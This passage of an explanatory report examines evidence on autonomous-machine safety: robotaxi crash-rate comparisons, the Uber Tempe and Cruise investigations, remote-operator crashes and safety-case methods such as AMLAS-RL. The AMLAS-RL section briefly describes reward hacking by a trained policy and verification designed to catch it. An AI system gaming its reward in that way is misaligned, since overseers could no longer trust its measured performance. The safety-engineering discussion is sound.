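Deaths alone are harder to compare. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths and a 20% chance of causing at most one, so only a record of no deaths would be convincing evidence that a fleet is safer, and even that would be barely enough. The proper benchmark would count vehicles in fatal crashes on these cities' ordinary streets, which may give a somewhat different number. Waymo says it doesn't yet have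 enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo reports far more of its crashes than human drivers do. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Human drivers report crashes to the police, if at all. A raw comparison would therefore count scraped bumpers for automated taxis, but only crashes serious enough for a police report for human drivers.

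Waymo's researchers restrict the comparison to injuries and airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. The rates for human drivers come from state crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. The researchers weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

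The human injury-crash rate also includes a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the correction divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human rate in the table would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, as Waymo acknowledges. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are.

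A fleet's crash rate must also be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes, if the company records only its own cars. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A company whose cars were driven to the same standard would record one crash per 100 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the first figure makes it look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

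### A study by the insurers' institute

Waymo chose the methods and employs the researchers, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

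For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed hundreds of duplicate crash records. They then removed about a quarter of the remaining crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They judged 22% of the 736 crashes left, which came from all companies, serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Given chance variation in a count of 64, the true reduction could be roughly 59% to 75%.

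The comparison is probably biased against Waymo, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a person should have reported and compared these with only the crashes that people did report. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported.

The two analyses agree about the direction but not about individual cities:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figure for injury crashes | IIHS's figure for police-reportable crashes |
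|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |

Of the four cities, San Francisco is where Waymo compares best with human drivers in its own analysis, but in the IIHS study it is the worst apart from Austin. Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in San Francisco and Phoenix, so most of the difference between the two cities in its analysis comes from the human rate, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The IIHS study covers earlier years and includes crashes that damaged only property, which police may record less often in some cities than in others. IIHS also warns that its Austin sample was small. For deciding whether to allow the cars in a new city, the overall result is a better guide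 than any single city's.

IIHS was more critical of the available data than of the cars. Its study found 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, a Waymo competitor, but IIHS could not tell whether that was many or few because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. In July, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* described Waymo as the only major operator that volunteered its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow, and the institute's president said the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

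### What an average can hide

Koopman and Widen object to judging automated cars by net risk, because a lower total can hide increased risk to one group. Waymo addresses this for the groups it lists, reporting 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But this breakdown can't rule out extra harm to a smaller group, such as the children around school buses in Koopman and Widen's example. Even if the cars were several times more dangerous to these children, the extra injuries might be too few to noticeably change the pedestrian figure.

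The safety gains also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes account for about half of their remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern in police-reportable crashes. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars only 40% less often. A car has less control over whether it is hit from behind, though how it brakes may still matter.

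Insurance data provide a test of Koopman and Widen's idea of risk subsidy, in which newer safety equipment is mistaken for better driving. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference. The claims mostly reflect crashes for which the Waymo car was liable, so these percentages aren't comparable with those that ignore fault.

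David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The weighting by location partly makes the trips comparable, but it doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if it carries a larger share of its passengers then. There is also no public crash rate for human taxi drivers. Zipper is right that the comparison is imperfect, but the remaining mismatches would have to be very large to cancel an 82% reduction.

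Empty cars could explain some of the reduction in injuries, since a Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. But airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, fell by the same percentage.

The benchmark is also the average driver, a lower standard than the careful and competent driver Britain uses. Waymo hasn't calculated a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But on Waymo's figures, such drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match its cars.

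All the crash rates so far leave out dangerous driving that didn't cause a crash. They are also calculated as if crashes were independent, so they can't be used to predict the cluster of crashes that a faulty update might cause.

### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop it. It started removing these safety monitors on 22 January 2026. Tesla's record is much shorter than Waymo's, and its first seven months reflect the combined performance of the car and the monitor.

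*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 in cars with monitors and 24 in driverless cars. The driverless count may be slightly too high, because AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* says a monitor was aboard in one of the August crashes.

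The mileage needs equal care because it has grown so fast. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) put Tesla's total without monitors at about 380,000 miles. *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (MundoNow, 2026) put it at nearly two million by the third-quarter results, and by 18 October it had passed 3.1 million. The crash reports stop at the end of September, so the two million figure is the right one to compare them with. Dividing the crashes by the October mileage would make the crash rate look about a third lower than it was.

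Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January for the period with monitors. Electrek made a similar raw count for Waymo in 2025.

| Fleet | Reported crashes | Approximate miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 |
| Tesla without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 |
| Waymo, to 2025 | 1,267 | 125 million | 10 |

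These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Tesla's driverless rate is based on only 24 crashes, so the true rate could be from about 8 to 18 per million miles, a range that includes Waymo's figure. The definition of a crash also changed in 2025. Before then, companies had to report incidents as small as scraping the underside of a car on a driveway, and most of Waymo's reports predate the change. Tesla's count might look worse if the same definition had applied to all the reports.

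Severity matters more than either total. Tesla's robotaxi crashes have mostly happened at low speed. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash and a maximum of 29 mph.

Mismatched crash definitions also undermine the claim that people drive more safely than these cars. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compares Tesla's rate of one crash per 55,000 miles with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. Tesla's figure includes minor contacts that nobody would report to the police. The human figure counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles, which would give about one per 300,000 miles. Jacobs also gives an estimate of one per 200,000 miles that allows for unreported crashes, but the definitions still don't match.

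#### What a monitor does to the rate

If a monitor prevents a share $c$ of the crashes that the software would otherwise have, the recorded rate is

$$\text{recorded rate} = (1-c)\times\text{rate without a monitor}.$$

Tesla's crash rate without monitors can't be calculated because, as Electrek points out, there are no data on how often the monitors prevent crashes. If they caught 72% of dangerous errors, the share of drivers who avoided the object in the test-track experiment, Tesla's 17.5 crashes per million miles would correspond to about 63 without monitors. If they caught 95%, it would correspond to 350.

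The rate was lower after the monitors left. The software may have improved, or the monitors may rarely have prevented crashes. Tesla may also have removed monitors first where the driving was easiest, and the amended rule may have required it to report fewer minor contacts. To use monitored miles as evidence about a driverless car, a company has to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it.

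Remote operators also complicate the count. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote employee was driving, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* had already described two of the Tesla crashes, both with a safety monitor in the car. These crashes reveal little about how the software steers, but they belong in the record because in most of them the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over.

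#### Zero injuries, by one definition

In October, Tesla published a safety report for its driverless fleet, with mileage for each city. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* lists the report's main results: no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance.

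Tesla's injury figure of zero counts only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. Waymo's method would include that crash. The exclusion is reasonable for judging blame, but it means that Tesla's zero and Waymo's 0.67 measure different things.

Even if the cars truly had no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, their rate could still be as high as 0.97 per million miles by the rule of three, which is higher than Waymo's rate. With one injury crash, the bound rises to about 1.5. That is half the human rate that Tesla estimates, so the record is encouraging if Tesla's estimate is sound and its cars drove on comparable roads. The mileage is far too low to draw any conclusions about deaths or serious injuries.

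Tesla also tests Cybercabs, its purpose-built taxis, with steering wheels and human drivers. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts four crashes with these cars, one at 53 mph. The crashes are in a separate federal file, and the totals of 43 robotaxi crashes and 3.1 million miles exclude these cars. According to AutoGuide, Tesla withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the software did.

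Crash records can also omit the worst crashes. In a letter about the driver-assistance system in Tesla's customer cars, the Office of Senator Markey warned that a car may send the company no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communications. Robotaxi operators are less likely to miss such a crash because they own the fleet and have to collect wrecked cars.

### Injuries from workplace robots

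Factories have used robots for much longer than cities have had robotaxis, yet the data on factory injuries are far poorer. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots, based on federal records of workplace deaths. In 78% of them, a robot running under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 from the severe-injury reports that employers send to the US workplace-safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in leg fractures.

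Neither study gives a rate per hour of work near a robot, because nobody records those hours. The totals mix robots behind fences with robots that share a bench with people, and learned controllers with hand-written ones. The second source covers only amputations, lost eyes and hospital stays, so it would omit a worker whose knuckles the bracket arm bruises twice a week.

The low totals are therefore weak evidence about the bracket arm's safety. Most of the accidents counted happened when somebody entered a cell meant to keep people out, and the arm works without a cell.

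A manufacturer could collect much better data at little cost. Suppose it has 500 bracket arms in use, each running 2,000 hours a year, and the tolerable level is one minor injury per arm in ten years, or one in 20,000 hours. By the rule of three, 60,000 hours without an injury would support a rate no higher than that, and the fleet would complete those hours in about three weeks. At exactly the tolerable level, the fleet would cause about 50 minor injuries a year, enough to study. The factories would have to log every knock, and workers would have to be sure that reporting one would not count against them.

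### New software and new places

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools the miles because smaller samples would have less statistical power, and notes that recent periods contribute more of the miles because the fleet has grown. Pooling is sensible for measuring what the service has done so far, but it could hide a bad update for some time.

Suppose a new version has injury crashes at twice the old version's rate. Over ten million miles, the old version would have about seven and the new one about 13. The old version would have 12 or more by chance about 4% of the time, so 12 is a sensible threshold for raising an alarm. An analyst using that threshold would still miss the worse version about three times in ten. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this test would take weeks. They have a crash with serious injury or death about once in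 90 million miles, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for hundreds of millions of miles.

A crash record also depends on the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five locations get no appreciable snow. None of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide, but this isn't evidence of highway safety if the cars weren't driving there. Tesla plans to move onto faster roads, MundoNow reports. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, NHTSA is looking into reports that Tesla's cars exceeded speed limits near schools, but nobody was hit, so a crash count would not include these incidents.

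Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, by testing it against set criteria, and later uses its crash record to check whether those tests work. A good record is some indirect evidence that the next release is safe, since the same process approved the earlier ones. This evidence is weaker if the new release changes more of the software or operates somewhere with different hazards, and a company deploying its first machine has no such record.

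Starting with a small deployment does not solve this problem. Suppose a hospital tries ten arms that hand instruments to nurses, using a controller that has passed brackets for three million hours without injuring anyone. The grip, the objects and the people are all new, so that record may not apply. If the ten arms run day and night for a month without hurting anyone, the hospital will have 7,300 hours of its own, which are enough to rule out only injury rates above about one per 2,400 hours. The nurses will already have taken that risk by then, so the hospital needs other evidence to justify switching on the arms.

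## What accident investigations show

Investigators who reconstruct a single accident can find out what the controller measured, how it interpreted the measurements, and what its designers relied on to prevent the harm. Crash rates don't include these details of how each crash happened.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg just before ten at night. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one Uber employee, the operator, in the driver's seat.

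The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software interpreted what it detected.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
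| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors worked, detecting Herzberg from about 107 metres away, roughly five times the distance the car needed to stop. The software predicted her movement from her past positions and the usual goal of the type of object it had classified her as. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, even though she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although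 Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that.

A safety filter that used these predictions would have let the car continue at full speed. A filter that assumed any nearby object might move sideways at walking pace would have braked, but it would also have braked for many people who were only waiting at the kerb.

### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber defined an emergency as one where the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or by increasing its deceleration (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back braking for one second to give itself time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

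If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. From 43 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop, so under Uber's limits the collision was already unavoidable. But police found that this car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and so stop in about 21 metres. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably at 20 mph or less rather than the actual 39 mph.

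The collision was therefore "unavoidable" partly because Uber had limited how sharply the car could brake. In effect, Uber let the car protect people only as far as it could while braking smoothly.

Uber had a safety reason to avoid false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, 25 were rear-end collisions by other vehicles. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable in experimental software. It objected that the delay, combined with a design that prevented hard braking once a crash was unavoidable, removed protection that the car needed.

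The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which the company rated the system's pedestrian braking, so the real system might have done worse.

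After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The delay may have been unnecessary all along or useful only at higher speeds.

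### Relying on the operator

With the Volvo system off and Uber's software not braking, only the operator could have prevented the collision. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The software's alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, which gave her far less time than drivers needed in the takeover experiments. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

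The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and it named the actual operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails.

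The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, and she bears some responsibility for that. But Uber already knew that operators broke the rule, because it had caught 18 of them using phones in the eleven months to February 2018, even though its managers seldom checked the in-car recordings. Enforcing the rule would have helped but would not have made operators reliable, since some drivers in the test-track experiment crashed while watching the road.

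Uber also made the operator's job harder. It expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, but the car did not alert them when it detected an emergency and began to hold back braking. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the person in the driver's seat, using a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. The NTSB thought the second person could also have noticed hazards and reminded the operator to watch the road.

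Of these decisions, only the delay and the braking limits traded safety for smoother driving. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking to avoid a technical conflict and removed the second employee to expand testing. Each decision might have seemed acceptable with an alert operator ready to take over, but together they left the operator as the only safeguard. Uber's head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

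### A fallback manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi slowed only slightly before hitting her.

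The taxi then stopped, as it should have. But Fortune (2024) reports that its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her about six metres and severely injured her, though she survived. According to Fox Business, Exponent found several errors behind the decision to move: the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong.

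Pulling over after a side impact is often sensible because it moves the car out of traffic. Designers commonly treat such a manoeuvre as a safe fallback, but in this case it was safe only if nobody was under the car. A fallback usually starts after something unexpected has happened, when the software is most likely to be wrong about its surroundings. The backup plan of a predictive safety filter has the same weakness.

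Staying put can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. But on an ordinary city street, a car that has hit something it can't identify could wait until somebody has looked underneath. This would block a lane for a while, which is minor compared with a severe injury.

The bracket arm needs the same analysis. An arm that returns to its rest position after any contact could drag a worker whose glove is caught in the gripper. If it freezes, it may keep squeezing the worker's fingers. If it switches off its motors, it may drop onto the worker's other hand. An assessor has to treat each of these responses as a hazard in itself, including when the arm has misidentified what it touched.

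Exponent's findings appeared in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to examine its response to the accident. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The technical findings are still fairly credible because they reflect badly on Cruise. The finding that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead regulators warrants more caution. According to Cruise's own summary of the report, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging at meetings with officials but did not mention the dragging aloud. An official who did not see or understand the video would have missed the main lesson of the accident, that the taxi caused further injury after it had stopped.

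### Remote operators who crashed the car

A company can try to solve this problem by asking a person to take over when the software is stuck. Tesla does this with its robotaxis. In May 2026, it published descriptions of 17 crashes that it had kept confidential, and in two of them a remote employee was driving.

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises Tesla's descriptions of the crashes, including two in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

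Three similar crashes followed. In May, a remote operator getting a car out of a dead end in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes two crashes in August, one into a parked SUV in Dallas and one into a dumpster in Austin, both at about 1 mph or less.

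These crashes show that a human backup can introduce a new failure. In the first two, the car was stationary until a remote operator moved it. A safety monitor was also in the car each time, so two people were supervising it when it crashed. Each may have relied on the other, but Tesla did not explain in its descriptions what the monitor did or why the remote operator misjudged the route.

Electrek suggests some general reasons why remote driving is difficult: the video arrives late over a mobile connection, and the operator sees less than a driver would and can't feel how the car is moving. Any of these could explain the fence collision, but the Houston stump was hidden, so a driver in the car might have hit it too.

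Tesla's crash reports can't show how dangerous remote driving is, because they leave out interventions that ended safely. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, which would be true however safe remote driving was. Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions. Five crashes in 100 interventions would be an alarming rate, but if there were 100,000 interventions, remote driving might be one of the safer parts of the service.

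Tesla limits the potential harm by allowing remote driving only below 10 mph, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). A car at 9 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 27 mph. Such a limit makes a crash less severe whatever mistake the operator makes, though even a slow car can crush someone against a wall.

#### Wrong advice about a school bus

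Waymo's remote staff normally advise the software, which can reject their advice. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company described one exception, in which specially trained staff can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used this function outside training.

A remote agent's advice can also make a car less safe. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB investigators found that the agent answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

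The car had already stopped safely and needed the agent only to decide when it could move again. Waymo could instead keep the car stationary for as long as its sensors detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer. The car would then sometimes wait behind a bus unnecessarily, for example if it mistook something else for a stop arm.

By then, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses, and more had followed after Waymo issued a recall and a software update in December. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company suspend its service when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety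 drivers in the cars.

Waymo's good overall crash record is a reason not to suspend the service, because some passengers might go back to more dangerous human drivers. It is a weaker reason to refuse a pause of a few hours on school days. The children at the bus also gain nothing directly from the ride, so this is the kind of risk transfer Koopman and Widen object to.

### What one accident can prove

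A single accident can disprove a general claim. Uber relied on operators to take over in an emergency, and the Tempe crash showed that they do not always do so. The San Francisco crash disproved the assumption that pulling over is always a safe response to a collision. An assessor who finds either assumption in another company's safety argument can reasonably ask for evidence that it holds there, even if that company has never had a serious crash.

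Investigations can't show how often such failures happen. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but one death in 50,000 trips is not a reliable estimate of the risk, partly because investigators looked at that route only after somebody had died there. Uber's earlier record also gave little warning. Another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and Uber's car had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Somebody who saw only that record might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

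Fixing the cause of one accident is limited evidence that the next version is safe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber's engineers had changed the software after studying that crash. Replaying the crash can confirm that they fixed the known fault, but the software might still fail in a new way around someone who is using a wheelchair or carrying a large box.

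Severe accidents are also an unrepresentative sample of a machine's failures, because the same failure often does no harm. The operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before she hit Herzberg. That lapse did no harm because nobody was crossing. Uber's camera also recorded it, and the NTSB concluded that regular reviews of such recordings could have revealed the problem without a crash.

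## What a safety case must show before deployment

The manufacturer of the bracket arm may have a proof about its filter, millions of simulated handovers, a trial with volunteers and a few months of factory records. None of these alone is enough to justify switching the arm on beside a worker. Engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulations have required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

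### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim specific enough to be disproved, such as "The arm never hits a free hand with more than 280 newtons", rather than "The arm is safe". The evidence for this claim might be force-gauge readings. The argument is the reason those readings support the claim, for instance that the testers used the highest permitted speed and the heaviest bracket. It also depends on assumptions, such as that the gripper keeps its padding.

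A careful author also records doubts. A doubt may concern the claim itself, for example if a worker breaks a finger, or the evidence, if nobody calibrated the gauge. It may also concern whether the evidence supports the claim, if the testers measured only head-on blows but the arm also swings sideways. The author answers each doubt or explains why the manufacturer accepts the remaining risk.

UL 4600, which the American standards body UL published in 2020 and Koopman helped to write, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case that addresses every item on a long list of hazards and common mistakes, or argues that the item doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and indicators that the developer tracks after release to check whether a claim has become false. Since it sets no maximum crash rate and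 no compulsory driving test, how much assurance the safety case provides depends heavily on the target the developer chooses and on how critical the assessor is.

### From a hazard to a trained policy

UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle, while AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the parts that use machine learning. AMLAS assumes supervised learning, in which testers can compare each output with a correct answer. Reinforcement learning usually has no list of correct actions, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method into AMLAS-RL. Each of its six stages adds an argument and evidence to the safety case. If a requirement fails at any stage, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

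The researchers demonstrated the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. In the first stage, the team describes the system and its surroundings and decides what the learned component must achieve. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in the unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. The collision limit protects people indirectly, because workers may get hurt recovering a damaged vehicle.

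In the second stage, the team turns these into requirements for the learned part. For a camera system, this could mean calculating how many pedestrians it can be allowed to miss. The requirements need little translation for a policy that drives the whole vehicle, because the policy's behaviour is the vehicle's behaviour, but the team must identify which ones conflict with the reward. Here, avoiding zones and collisions could slow the vehicle's progress, so the engineers had to choose between a penalty and a separate limit.

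The third stage changes most when the controller learns from a reward. In supervised learning, the team checks that its data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so the team has to check the simulator and the training plan instead. The simulated vehicle must move as the real one would, the simulator must supply the same kind of sensor readings and cover the conditions of use, and training must include enough different situations. The team also writes two test plans before training begins, one for the developers and one for a separate verification team. The developers never see the second plan, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

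In the fourth stage, the developers train the vehicle by rewarding it for getting closer to the goal and deducting 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They log the reward function because a policy can earn a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. In the fifth stage, the verification team looks for such behaviour by measuring what the vehicle does, without relying on its reward.

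| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two of its three requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised going back to the third stage.

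An assessor should also have scrutinized the general results more closely. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the test results are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 15.9. The success rates are also too close to 60% to establish that the vehicle meets the requirement. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need roughly 40,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%.

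The paper's formulas contain two slips that an independent reader of a safety case should catch. The reward formula subtracts negative costs, so as printed it would reward the vehicle with 10 points for every collision. The formal version of the requirements also swaps the codes for arriving and colliding, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest the software itself was correct.

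In the sixth stage, the team installs the policy in the complete system and logs its errors. One wrong output may be enough to explain a supervised component's failure, but for a policy trained by reward, Imrie and colleagues recommend recording the sequence of states that led to the failure. For example, a vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which the reward permits but which may damage the cargo. They discuss this stage only hypothetically because their vehicle failed the previous one.

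*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFE-RL, which replaces claims with 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Engineers must support each answer with evidence. Three people tried it on designs for drones and small ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect situations unlike those in its training. One engineer described a statistical measure of how unusual each observation was. Another admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would have some form of anomaly detection, but the published example still marks that answer with a tick.

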